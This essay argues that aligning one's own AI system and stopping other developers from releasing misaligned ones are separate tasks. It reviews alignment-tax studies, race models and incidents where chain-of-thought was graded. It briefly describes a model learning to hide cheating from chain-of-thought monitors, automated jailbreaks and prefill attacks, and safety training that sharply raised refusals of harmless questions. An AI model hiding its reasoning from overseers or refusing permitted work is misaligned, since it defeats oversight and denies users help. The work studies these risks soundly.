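# Why aligning AI and stopping others from building misaligned AI are separate tasks

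## The two tasks and how to tell them apart

Preventing disasters from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) includes two tasks. One is alignment, which means making an AI system try to do what the people responsible for it intend. The other is stopping other companies, governments and armed forces from building or releasing powerful misaligned systems. People often speak as though success at the first task would also accomplish the second.

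Suppose that companies A and B are both close to building a very capable system. Company A solves alignment completely, so its system does what A's staff intend, both in tests and after release, and A has good evidence that it will continue to. Company B is a few months behind and does not use A's methods, perhaps because they take too long or because B's engineers trust their own. B releases a system that pursues aims nobody at B chose, and the damage reaches far beyond B's customers. A's success did nothing to prevent this, because A aligned only its own system. *Alignment is not all you need* treats this as a coordination problem in which developers that slow down for safety risk losing ground to less careful competitors, and the rush to deploy can lead developers to implement even a finished solution badly.

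### Terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training, in which a computer adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the program until its outputs fit the training data or score well. An AI system is a model plus the software around it. A frontier developer is an organisation, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that builds AI systems at or near the highest current capability.

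The word "try" in the definition separates alignment from skill, because a system that tries to do a task can still fail for lack of ability. "Try" refers to the direction of the system's behaviour, whether or not the system has wishes. OpenAI's GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, had many skills but little alignment. It predicted the next word of a text and did not follow instructions. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* recounts that a user could still type a list of fruits with their French names, leave the last name blank, and expect GPT-3 to fill it in correctly. Alignment techniques then turned those abilities into a product that anyone could use.

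A misaligned AI system is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Alignment research develops methods for making AI systems aligned and for checking that they are. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* calls this checking assurance. Assurance could turn out to be much harder than making a system aligned, because developers shape a model by trial and error and cannot determine its aims by inspecting the result. The post argues that when a company calls its model aligned, it means that the model seems aligned to the company's own staff. If so, no real developer can yet show that it has done what company A has done.

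Prevention work is strategy, policy or technical work meant to stop other actors from building or releasing misaligned AI.

Other writers use "alignment" differently. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, separate three ideals that go by the name: that a system reliably does the tasks people give it, that its use does not worsen harmful social trends, and that a highly capable future system does not work towards taking control from humans. These can conflict. For example, training a model to make fewer false statements makes it a more reliable tool, but a researcher worried about takeover may object that it also makes a possibly misaligned system more competent. The definition used here draws on the first and third ideals. It takes the developers' intentions as the standard, as the first does, and applies that standard to the aims a system pursues, which are the concern of the third.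 It leaves out social effects, so a recommendation system that does exactly what its owner wants and makes its users miserable still counts as aligned.

One reason to prefer this narrow definition is that it keeps the two tasks separate. If alignment instead meant that AI as a whole turns out well for humanity, A could not succeed, by definition, while B's system was loose. We would then need another name for the practical difference between the two tasks.

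### What kind of work, and whose systems

Alignment and prevention differ in whether the work concerns one's own AI systems or other people's. People usually sort work on AI risk differently, by whether it is technical (writing code and running experiments) or institutional (drafting rules and negotiating). Either task can involve either kind of work, so equating technical work with alignment and institutional work with prevention is an easy mistake.

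| | Technical work | Institutional work |
|---|---|---|
| One's own systems | Training methods that bring a model's behaviour into line with its developer's intentions; tools for inspecting what the model has learned | A company's own rules on when it may release a model; an internal safety review board |
| Other people's systems | Evaluations that a regulator can run on any developer's model; chip-based verification, which lets an inspector confirm what a developer's hardware is computing | Laws that bind every developer in a country; treaties between states |

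Prevention work takes up the whole lower row, and half of that row is engineering. A treaty that limits the training of large models is of little use if no signatory can tell whether the others are complying, and people who understand chips and software have to develop the ways to check. Release rules, by contrast, are institutional, and they may keep company A from releasing a bad model, but they don't constrain company B.

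The same tool can belong in either row. A test for dangerous behaviour concerns A's own system when A's engineers run it before a launch, and B's system when a government inspector with the power to block B's launch runs it. The code may be identical in both cases, but who runs the test and what they can do with the result are different.

### Where the distinction comes from

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), an early research agenda, distinguishes AI governance from AI safety. Safety covers the technical questions of how people build AI, while governance covers the institutions and contexts in which they build and use it. Governance tries to ensure that these people have the goals, incentives, time, training and resources to act for the benefit of humanity. Dafoe adds in a footnote that the two can serve as "exclusive (and exhaustive)" categories for the work needed to build beneficial AI.

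Dafoe lists four sources of catastrophic risk: lasting totalitarian rule based on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, war between great powers, superhuman systems not fully aligned with human values, and a slow erosion of values as competition forces everyone to trade what they care about for power and wealth. Only the third is a failure of alignment in the ordinary sense. Totalitarian rule, for example, could work very well with obedient machines. But politics also affects the risk of misalignment. Dafoe thinks misalignment is much more likely if laboratories and countries are racing, since safety measures plausibly take time and resources.

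So his agenda includes the question of whose systems are involved, though it is divided mainly by the other distinction. He asks readers to imagine a leading laboratory that expects, with a big push, to reach superhuman abilities in strategic fields within 6 to 24 months. What the laboratory should do depends on how hard safety is and on who else is close to those abilities.

How hard it is to make AI safe helps determine how much prevention work the world needs. Dafoe describes this link with the safety production function, which relates what a developer puts in (computing power, money, talent, time for evaluation) to the safety that results. Opinions differ about its shape. On the easy view, a developer can reliably prevent catastrophe for perhaps 1 to 10% of the cost of developing the system. On the medium view, it costs 10 to 100%, and much depends on whether profit, lawsuits and regulation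 push companies to pay. On the hard view, safety costs more than the whole of development, like building a spacecraft for a moon landing without ever having done a test launch. Dafoe expects the problem to be manageable without radical new institutions if safety reduces performance only a little and a small lead in performance brings little reward. Governance becomes much harder if safety is expensive and the rewards go to whoever is slightly ahead.

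His two categories overlap more than the footnote suggests. He asks whether outsiders could verify that a developer complies with a safety policy, and whether engineers could separate a machine's objectives from its capabilities, so that inspectors could examine the objectives without learning trade secrets. Answering these questions takes technical research, and institutions would use the results.

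Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* draws the distinction differently. It defines alignment as getting an AI system to try to do, or succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants, and existential safety as preventing AI technology from posing risks as grave as human extinction. Alignment therefore concerns a system and someone it serves, while existential safety covers the whole technology, whoever owns it. Critch says about half of his motive for writing was concern that alignment research usually studies one human and one AI system, and that progress on that case is inadequate for a world with many of both.

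In a discussion of the theory of agents, he gives a calculation that also helps here. Suppose some operation involving AI happens a million times around the world, each time with a small, independent chance of a catastrophe. If *p* is the chance that a single operation is safe, the chance that all of them are safe is *p* raised to the millionth power. To be just 55% sure of avoiding catastrophe, *p* has to be about 99.99994%. Now suppose companies A and B each run half of the operations. If A's carry no risk and B's are each 99.999% safe, the chance of a catastrophe is still over 99%, all of it from B's operations.

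Critch also scored research areas by how much they help existential safety, and he calls the scores entirely subjective. He gives 1 out of 10 to preference learning, which teaches a system what its user wants and is about as central to alignment as any area on his list. He also gives 1 to robustness to unfamiliar conditions, which he thinks companies will pursue anyway because they cannot sell products without it. He gives 8 to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and to research on accountability. People who expect very capable systems to be hard to align have reason to doubt the low scores, since a company can sell a product that works well enough today without knowing how to align its successors.

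The high scores come partly from Critch's idea of governance demands, meaning social and political pressure for AI to have or avoid certain effects. A legislature is unlikely to require something that looks impossible, and companies can easily call a demand unreasonable when the technique for meeting it is ten years away. Researchers who develop the technique early remove that excuse. Critch considers this the most important thing a computer scientist can do for existential safety, and it is another example of technical work aimed at other people's systems.

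*Safety isn't safety without a social model* takes the separation further, arguing that whether a technical advance in AI safety or alignment helps always depends on who uses it. A system that obeys its user will also obey a user who asks for help building an unsafe one. A commenter on the post agreed that this is dangerous but described it as a case where "we successfully aligned AI and things went wrong anyway". The commenter added that research on obedience can still be worth doing if unintended aims are a much larger danger than bad users. Both points seem right. The first fits the definition of alignment used here and supports the point that matters for the case of A and B, that disaster can follow even when alignment succeeds.

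### Casper's strategies and requirements

Casper's *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI* sorts work on reducing the risk from transformative AI (TAI), here meaning systems powerful enough to do catastrophically dangerous things, into three strategies. The first is to make it easier to build safer AI, and his main example is alignment research. The second is to make it harder to build less safe AI, through regulators, audits, limits on the supply of hardware and efforts to avoid arms races. The third is to respond to problems as they arise, by giving governments powers to act quickly against firms doing risky things, improving cybersecurity, and adding emergency switches for parts of the financial system or the internet.

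Casper groups governance that promotes healthy research norms with alignment research, because both make safer AI easier to build. So he too doesn't divide the field into technical work and governance. Emergency response doesn't fit in the four-cell table, since it starts after both alignment and prevention have failed. Casper thinks there may be a decent amount of time for it, because an AI system would struggle to gain influence over the world for some of the same reasons that people and companies do.

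Casper then asks what would have to be true for the danger to end for good. He calls whatever set of actors controls transformative AI the "TAI regime" and lists five properties it should have. The regime must be exclusive, meaning closed to those who would cause havoc if they joined. It must be benevolent enough to aim for a good future, and stable enough that nobody overthrows or corrupts it. It must also solve alignment well enough that its own systems do not cause major risks. The fifth property is resilience to disasters that happen anyway, which Casper describes only as really nice to have.

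Company A meets the alignment requirement but fails on exclusivity because B also exists, and Casper gives reasons to expect a rival like B. Competing groups often make similar breakthroughs at nearly the same time. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and Meta's Make-A-Video, which turn text into pictures or video, all came out between April and November of the same year. Shutting out a rival is also difficult. Espionage is illegal, competition law may prevent a company from crushing its rival in the market, and a competitor on another continent is even harder to exclude. Stability also has a poor historical record. The longest-lasting continuous government Casper can find, the republic of Venice, survived 1,100 years and changed a good deal in that time.

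Casper matches making safer AI easier to build with only the alignment requirement. He matches making unsafe AI harder to build with exclusivity and benevolence, and emergency response with stability and resilience. A commenter thought that alignment research might also bring benevolence. Casper accepted that lowering the alignment tax (the extra cost or lost performance of an aligned system) could make well-meaning developers more competitive, but only where the work helps those developers in particular. He pointed out that a system well aligned to a terrorist's goals would be very bad.

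Another commenter doubted that this was a problem about AI. They argued that if technology keeps making irreversible destruction easier, the world needs a general way to govern dangerous inventions, and that solving alignment would at least give the world some time before the next one. Casper replied that many of the measures he had in mind are specific to AI, and left open which kind of governance matters more. The objection applies better to the misuse of aligned systems than to prevention work as defined here, because misaligned AI is by definition an AI problem.

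### The objection that governance is the medium of alignment

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, rejects the idea that alignment is an engineering task with governance added on. He borrows a framework from economics in which a principal, such as an employer, hands a task to an agent, such as an employee. In his version the agent is an AI system, and things can go wrong along three axes. The system's formal objective may poorly represent what people want. People may lack the information to judge what the system is doing. The system may also serve some of the people concerned at the expense of others.

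LaCroix's running example is predictive policing. The stated goal is to reduce crime, but developers cannot measure future crime, so they train the software on past arrests, which record where police have been as much as where crimes took place. The software sends more officers to the same neighbourhoods, they make more arrests, and those arrests become new training data. The residents who are harmed have the least power to correct the model. A better algorithm would fix only part of this. LaCroix argues that institutions decide which objectives a system optimises, who may inspect it and whose interests count, so governance is the "primary medium" of alignment.

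LaCroix would also reject the opening case's premise that a company can align a complex general system "perfectly". In his view, alignment is always alignment for someone and always a matter of degree. Company A's product may suit A's shareholders and harm people who never agreed to its use. He says that for sufficiently complex objectives, nobody can measure the degree of misalignment even in principle. The auditors and regulators he wants to strengthen would therefore have to work with the same imperfect measures. He answers that they must weigh likely harms and benefits under uncertainty, and ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs.

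Much of this is persuasive, and it weakens the distinction between technical and institutional work, because somebody has to choose what a training method aims at, and that choice is never purely technical. But LaCroix does not deny that the technical work exists or matters. He says his account complements techniques such as training on human feedback and interpretability tools, and he insists that progress on one axis does not guarantee progress on another.

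The distinction between one's own systems and other people's still holds when alignment is less than perfect. If a fair procedure finds A's system in the opening case aligned enough for everyone it affects, B's system still does the same damage. LaCroix lists internal safety review boards alongside external regulators and liability law as institutions that control objectives. They belong together in his framework because each limits what developers may optimise for. But they differ in reach, since company A can set up its own review board whenever it likes, while stopping B's release takes a regulator with authority over B.

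## Why an alignment method does not protect against developers who do not use it

If company A publishes everything it knows about aligning its system, company B could align its own system too. But B's engineers have to learn of the method, B's managers have to accept the time and money it takes, the engineers have to apply it correctly, and nobody may undo it later. If any of these steps fails, B's system can still be misaligned.

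### Learning of the method

Developer A has to choose to publish its method, and has a reason to keep it secret if it gives A a market advantage. Even a published method may not suit developer B's model. Many safety-training methods date from before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step in a chain of thought before they answer. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reasoning model can write harmful details in its chain of thought and then refuse the request in its final answer. A developer who checks only final answers would miss those details.

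Developers who know of a method may still not adopt it. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) lists five published alternatives to the standard training techniques, none of them widely adopted by industry. The paper doesn't explain why, and some of the five may not be good enough.

### Accepting the cost

The alignment tax is the extra money, developer time and computing power needed to make a system aligned, plus any performance lost, according to markovial and Dakara's encyclopedia entry on the term. They describe two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system works as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to release the unaligned version. With the maximum tax, aligning a system makes it useless, so a developer must choose between an unaligned system and none. They expect the real tax to lie somewhere in between. Even with no tax, B could fail at one of the other steps.

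In a 2020 talk summarised in the wiki entry *Alignment tax*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished between paying the tax and reducing it. Companies and governments might accept the extra cost because someone persuades them individually, or because they agree to pay it together. Researchers can reduce the tax by improving easily aligned algorithms until they can compete, or by lowering the tax on algorithms that developers already use. Reducing the tax is alignment research, which also makes B easier to persuade, while getting B to pay through an agreement is prevention work.

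How much tax a developer can bear depends on how it competes. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes three kinds of competitiveness. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks as well as rival systems, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if its developer can finish it sooner than rivals, or not much later. These roughly match the three parts of the tax: lost performance, extra computing power and extra developer time.

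Kokotajlo uses three scenarios to show how the importance of an AI system's cost, performance and completion date can vary. He doesn't present any of them as the most likely. In the first, one laboratory's system passes a certain level and then improves so fast that whoever has it gains control of the future. A project whose system is twice as capable at half the price loses if it takes 100 days longer. In the second, billions of AI agents gradually take over the world economy across several decades. Which designs spread depends on their cost and performance, and the date hardly matters. In the third, powerful factions struggle for almost ten years, mostly through propaganda and coalition-building. The factions with the most capable AI advisers win, and the price of those advisers matters much less.

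A method that works in one of these worlds can fail in another. Kokotajlo guesses that value learning, which trains state-of-the-art systems to have human values, would be slow to get right but would then add little cost and sacrifice little performance. It would therefore suit the slow economic takeover but be ready too late for the fast race. He guesses the opposite about iterated distillation and amplification, which trains a system to imitate humans and then scales it up while trying to keep it aligned. It might be ready in time but cost more and perform worse. Those drawbacks would hardly matter in the fast race, since the first project over the threshold could attract the money to pay for them. He calls these judgments "hot takes", but they show why a single figure for the tax can be misleading.

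Kokotajlo worries that an unaligned system will cut ethical corners that an aligned one will not, and gain an advantage. If the advantage is small, as it may be, it matters only when competition on cost and performance is extremely intense. But very intense competition to finish first is also dangerous, because alignment takes time. Kokotajlo therefore suggests hoping for something in between, with moderate competition to finish first.

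### What safety training costs in performance

If the tax is close to zero, B has little reason to refuse the method. Some recent measurements suggest the tax can be that low, but they cover something narrower than alignment as defined here. Researchers train a model to refuse harmful requests, then measure how much worse it does at mathematics, science or coding, a loss they call a safety tax.

Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Training on refusals that included a short, fixed piece of reasoning cut the share of harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. Training on refusals with long chains of thought lowered accuracy by only 7 points but left harmful answers at 30.8%. Both training runs took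 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, so nearly all of the downside was lost performance. After training on the long refusals, a different model, LIMO32B, scored 8 points lower on a graduate-level science test and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

The choice of training data explains part of the loss in accuracy. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on three sets of safety data, and its average accuracy fell from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%, depending on the set. They suspected that the examples did harm because other models had written them in different styles, so they had the model rewrite each example in its own words before training on it. Accuracy was then between 42.3% and 48.7%, and safety scores were about as high as before.

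If this explanation is right, the tax depends partly on which model is trained, and examples that A prepared for its own model may reduce the performance of B's model more than that of A's. The results of Huang and colleagues fit this. The long refusals came from a DeepSeek model, and training on them lowered another DeepSeek model's science test score by only 1 point, compared with 7 for s1.1-32B. But the training also had less effect on the DeepSeek model's harmful answers, so its score may have fallen less because the training changed the model less overall.

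*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that earlier remedies reduced the tax but still left a slight loss. Sun and colleagues have since come closer to removing it. They define the tax as the drop in a model's average reasoning score caused by safety training, or zero if the score does not drop:

*T* = max(0, score before − score after)

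Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. At each step, their method calculates one adjustment that would improve safety, *s*, and another that would improve reasoning, *r*. If the two partly oppose each other, meaning that their inner product *s·r* is negative, the method replaces *s* with

*s* − (*s·r* / |*r*|²) *r*

This removes the part of the safety adjustment that works against reasoning and leaves the rest. The guarantee is only approximate because it holds for very small steps, and small errors can add up over a long training run.

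The measured losses in capability were nevertheless small. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from 65.5 to 64.8 in average capability, while its average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8. A model with 14 billion parameters improved on both, from 73.4 to 73.8 in capability and from 65.8 to 94.3 in safety. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.6 to 85.3 on a test of general knowledge.

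Those averages leave out some drawbacks. On one coding test, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8 to 33.7. In tests of excessive caution, the method raised the share of harmless questions the model refused from 5% to 48%. Extra training on harmless questions reduced this to 22%, which a customer would still notice, and lowered safety by about 3 points. Part of the tax is now expense rather than lost performance, because the method needs a second AI model to grade the answers, and for DeepSeek-R1 the team used 1,024 processors.

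The reply that the alignment tax may be near zero is therefore fairly strong for the kind of safety training that companies already do, but much weaker for systems more capable than the people supervising them. A model that refuses harmful requests may still pursue aims its developers did not intend, and nobody knows how large the tax would be for ruling that out. Dafoe's pessimistic view of the tax could still prove correct.

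### Who bears the cost of a disaster

A developer may refuse even a small tax if most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Say that a developer gains 10 from releasing a system, and that the release carries a 1% chance of a disaster. The disaster would cost the developer 100 and everyone together, including the developer, 10,000. The expected results are:

- for the developer, 10 − 0.01 × 100 = +9
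- for everyone, 10 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −90

A developer that considers only its own gains and losses will release an AI system as long as the chance of disaster is below 10%, but release is worthwhile for everyone together only if that chance is below 0.1%. Between those limits, release is in the developer's interest but not the public's.

If the developer has a method that removes the risk completely but carries an alignment tax of 3, using it leaves the developer with 7. That is less than the 9 it expects without the method, so the developer doesn't use it. This leaves the developer 2 better off and everyone combined an expected 97 worse off. The developer would willingly pay at most 1 for the method, because that is its own expected loss from a disaster. Alignment research could get the method adopted by bringing the tax below 1. A law could also get it adopted by making the developer pay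 for more of the damage, though a company cannot pay more than it owns.

The numbers are invented and leave out customers' gains from the system, which would have to exceed 90 to make the unaligned release worthwhile for everyone. The problem remains even if the disaster would kill the developer's own staff. They have a strong reason to avoid it, but their own lives are a small part of the total loss.

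Developer B can have good commercial reasons to align its system only well enough to sell it. Few customers want software that ignores their instructions, as GPT-3 did, so the market pushes B to fix that kind of failure. But customers cannot see a 1% chance of a harm that has never happened, and most of the people it would hurt are not customers, so the market puts less pressure on B to prevent it.

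DeepSeek-R1 is a small piece of evidence that weak safeguards don't stop a model from becoming influential. Huang and colleagues credit its release in January 2025 with setting off a race to build reasoning models, because it matched OpenAI's o1 on standard tests. They also cite researchers who reported that automatically generated prompts got past its safeguards every time. But most buyers don't look for resistance to such attacks, so the case doesn't show that they would accept a system that works against them.

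A more ambitious reply is that a company needs alignment to win the race. Supporters argue that as AI becomes more powerful, the public, the press, company boards and governments will not let anyone release a system with, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity. Current alignment methods depend on people judging a model's outputs, and will stop working once people cannot understand those outputs. On this view, the company that can convince everyone its system is safe will be able to release it and its rivals will not, so even a company that only wants to beat its rivals should invest heavily in alignment. Supporters point to the covid pandemic, when societies that had paid little attention in February 2020 were in lockdown a few weeks later.

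Public pressure could well have this effect in some countries. But the argument assumes that people outside the company can stop a release, and giving them that power is prevention work. In the example, a government that blocks unaligned releases reduces the developer's gain from an unaligned release to zero, so the 7 from an aligned release becomes its best option. Without such a government, the developer still prefers the 9 from an unaligned release. Pressure on releases also does little about systems that a company trains and uses only internally. If alignment does decide who wins, A has even more reason to keep its method secret, and B then cannot get past the first step.

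### Applying it correctly

Developers can also fail to carry out a practice they have chosen. Staff can read a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a task. This works less well if training rewards or penalises the content of the chain of thought, since the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts and cheat anyway. A developer can avoid this by keeping the chain of thought away from the grader, the software that scores the model's work during training.

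Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, accidentally let the grader see the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate, earlier error had exposed the chain of thought in far fewer Opus 4.6 episodes. The post speculates that checking 100 random examples would probably have revealed the larger error, and that a fairly reliable process for catching such mistakes could have been set up in a couple of person-weeks.

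A commenter doubted that the error did any harm, because it affected office work, computer use and some science tasks, where the score should depend only on whether the model completed the task. Another replied that even on those tasks, a grader could easily mark a model down for writing that it meant to cheat. According to the post, Anthropic did not treat readable reasoning as a top priority, so it may take more care with the measures it relies on most.

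The post also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI had made the same mistake. OpenAI's account of it, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, describes no clear loss in the company's ability to monitor its models, but does not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that OpenAI found the mistake by building an automatic detector and running it on past training runs.

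The damage may well be slight in both cases. Still, OpenAI had a policy against grading the chain of thought and broke it without noticing. Company B would have at least as many chances to get a method wrong, because it would be working from someone else's published description.

### Keeping it in place

Later training can undo alignment, even when nobody intends it to. The risk is greatest with open weights, which are model parameters that a developer publishes so that anyone can run and modify the model. For example, one openly available Qwen model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the test questions that Huang and colleagues used. Other researchers trained it on worked examples to improve its reasoning, and the result was s1.1-32B. Average reasoning accuracy rose from 40.8% to 63.4%, but the share of harmful answers rose to 60.4%. Two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model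 gave harmful answers to 50.7% and 29.5% of the questions.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which compares 32 models, warns that later training and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, may systematically weaken safety. It also found risks in commercial services that let users write the first words of a model's reply, which can lead the model to continue with something it would otherwise refuse.

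Some people deliberately remove safeguards by training a model on harmful examples. If developer A runs its model only on its own servers, it can correct or withdraw the model. Once A has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies, and everyone who modifies one becomes another developer whose choices affect safety. Restoring safeguards can be quick, since refusal training on s1.1-32B took 10 minutes, but whoever holds the copy must be willing to do it and accept the loss of accuracy.

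### Several developers at once

Suppose five developers each have a 90% chance of completing all four steps. That is already demanding, since four independent steps would each have to succeed about 97.4% of the time. If the developers are also independent of one another, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves about a 41% chance that at least one releases a system without properly applied alignment.

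Real developers' outcomes are related because they hire from the same pool of people, use the same published tools and may answer to the same regulator. In the table, each developer's chance of success stays at 0.9, and only the relationship between their failures changes. In the shared-flaw case, there is a 5% chance of a flaw that defeats the method for everyone, and otherwise the developers succeed or fail independently.

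| How failures are related | Chance that all five succeed | Chance that all five fail |
|---|---|---|
| No two developers ever fail together | 0.50 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.59 | 0.00001 |
| 5% chance of a shared flaw | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| All succeed or all fail together | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The average number of developers that fail is 0.5 in every row. If one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, it is better for failures to occur together, because that makes it more likely that no developer fails. If well-aligned systems could contain a misaligned one, the last column matters more, and a flaw in a tool that every developer uses becomes the greater danger. A law that required all five developers to use the method, and required checks that they did, would link their results and also raise the 0.9 probability. Competition could link their results while lowering that probability, if developers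 dropped a costly method because their competitors had.

Company A can barely improve these odds by perfecting its own work. If A is certain to succeed and the other four each still have an independent 0.9 chance of success, the chance that all five succeed rises only from 0.59 to 0.66. Each company would need about a 0.98 chance of success to bring the chance that all five succeed to 0.9.

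## How rivalry between developers sets the time available for alignment

An alignment method also has to arrive in time. Researchers must find it, and developers must adopt it, before anyone builds a system that would be catastrophic if misaligned. If developer *i* will build such a system *Dᵢ* months from now, the time available is the smallest of these numbers:

*T* = min(*D*₁, *D*₂, …, *Dₙ*)

If finding the method takes *F* months and adopting it takes another *A* months, alignment is ready in time when

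*F* + *A* ≤ *T*

A developer that waits for the method never breaks this condition, because waiting moves its own date past *F* + *A*. The danger comes from developers who would go ahead without the method, called "careless" here even though some may be confident that their system is safe.

### Why the earliest date matters more than the average

Suppose five careless developers are 30, 48, 54, 60 and 68 months away from building a dangerous system, and an alignment method will take 36 months to find and 9 to adopt. The fastest developer will finish 15 months before the method is ready, even though the average developer is 52 months away, 7 months more than the method needs.

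Persuading the four slower developers to wait two more years would raise the average to about 71 months but leave the time available at 30 months. Persuading only the fastest to wait two years would move its date to month 54, but another developer would finish at month 48. The time available would therefore grow by 18 months, which is just enough in this example.

Extra developers also tend to bring the earliest date forward, even if none of them is unusually fast. If each developer's date is equally likely to fall anywhere between two and seven years from now, and the dates are independent, the expected earliest date is 2 + 5/(*n* + 1) years away for *n* developers. That is four and a half years for one developer, about two years and ten months for five, and under two and a half years for ten. Real developers' dates are correlated, as are their chances of success, so each newcomer probably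 brings the earliest date forward by less than this.

A careful developer that is ahead of careless ones can use its lead to work on safety and still finish first. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out how much of the lead it would actually use this way by modeling AI development as a race.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's system succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

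A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. The follower's expected results are:

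- if it lets the leader win, *s*(1 − *e*)
- if it overtakes, just under *s* − Δ

The follower has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have and still win, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.5, the follower would overtake it, because overtaking would be worth almost 0.3 to the follower and the leader's victory only 0.25. Halving the lead to 0.1 raises the risk to 80%. Halving the enmity to 0.25 instead lowers the risk to 20%.

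These are the safest results in which neither team would gain by changing its choice alone. In the 60% case, the follower's safety level is 0.2. If it dropped to 0.1, the leader would have to drop to 0.3 to stay ahead, and again neither would gain by changing alone. The follower has no good reason to go that low, but it might if it panicked or misjudged the leader.

The paper's surprising result is about information. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a number called µ. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so a large µ means that ability matters more than cutting corners. Working through the model for a few settings gives these risks of disaster:

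| Setting | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. When teams know only their own capability, the weak teams take the big risks, so a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak. When teams also know each other's capabilities, even a very capable leader cuts its safety level if another team is close behind. Which of these two conditions is worse depends on µ and the enmity between teams.

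This result is a problem for anyone who wants more openness between developers. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach. But their result concerns knowledge of capability, and an inspector could in principle confirm that a rival takes precautions without revealing how advanced the rival is.

Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful. In a discussion of the paper titled *AI arms race*, a reader argued that teams may need some safety for their systems to work at all, and suggested adding a government regulator. The safety scale is also crude. Disaster is certain at one end and impossible at the other, so the model cannot represent research that makes a careless developer's system somewhat less dangerous. The paper lists refinements it leaves out, such as uncertain information and different levels of enmity between different teams.

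The model's most important omission for the two tasks is what happens after the first system is built. In the model, the race ends there, and if the winner's system works, everyone is safe and nobody builds a misaligned one a few months later. The model gives a reason to expect small leads and bitter rivalries to reduce safety, but its percentages aren't estimates of any real risk.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result from a different starting point. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they devote a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

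When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained in a 2026 article published by her public policy school, UChicago Harris, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it might as well try to win. This could help explain why some company leaders warn about AI but build it anyway.

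In this model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, which leaves less time for alignment. But if there are only a few firms, it can also make AGI safer when it arrives, because the firms can do more safety work.

### An experiment with paid players

People may not do what equations show would best serve their aims. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race online for money. Each participant represented a technology company and competed against one other participant. In every round, each chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps.

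Choosing Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units rather than 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

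The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would choose more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that players' general attitude to gambling would predict their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

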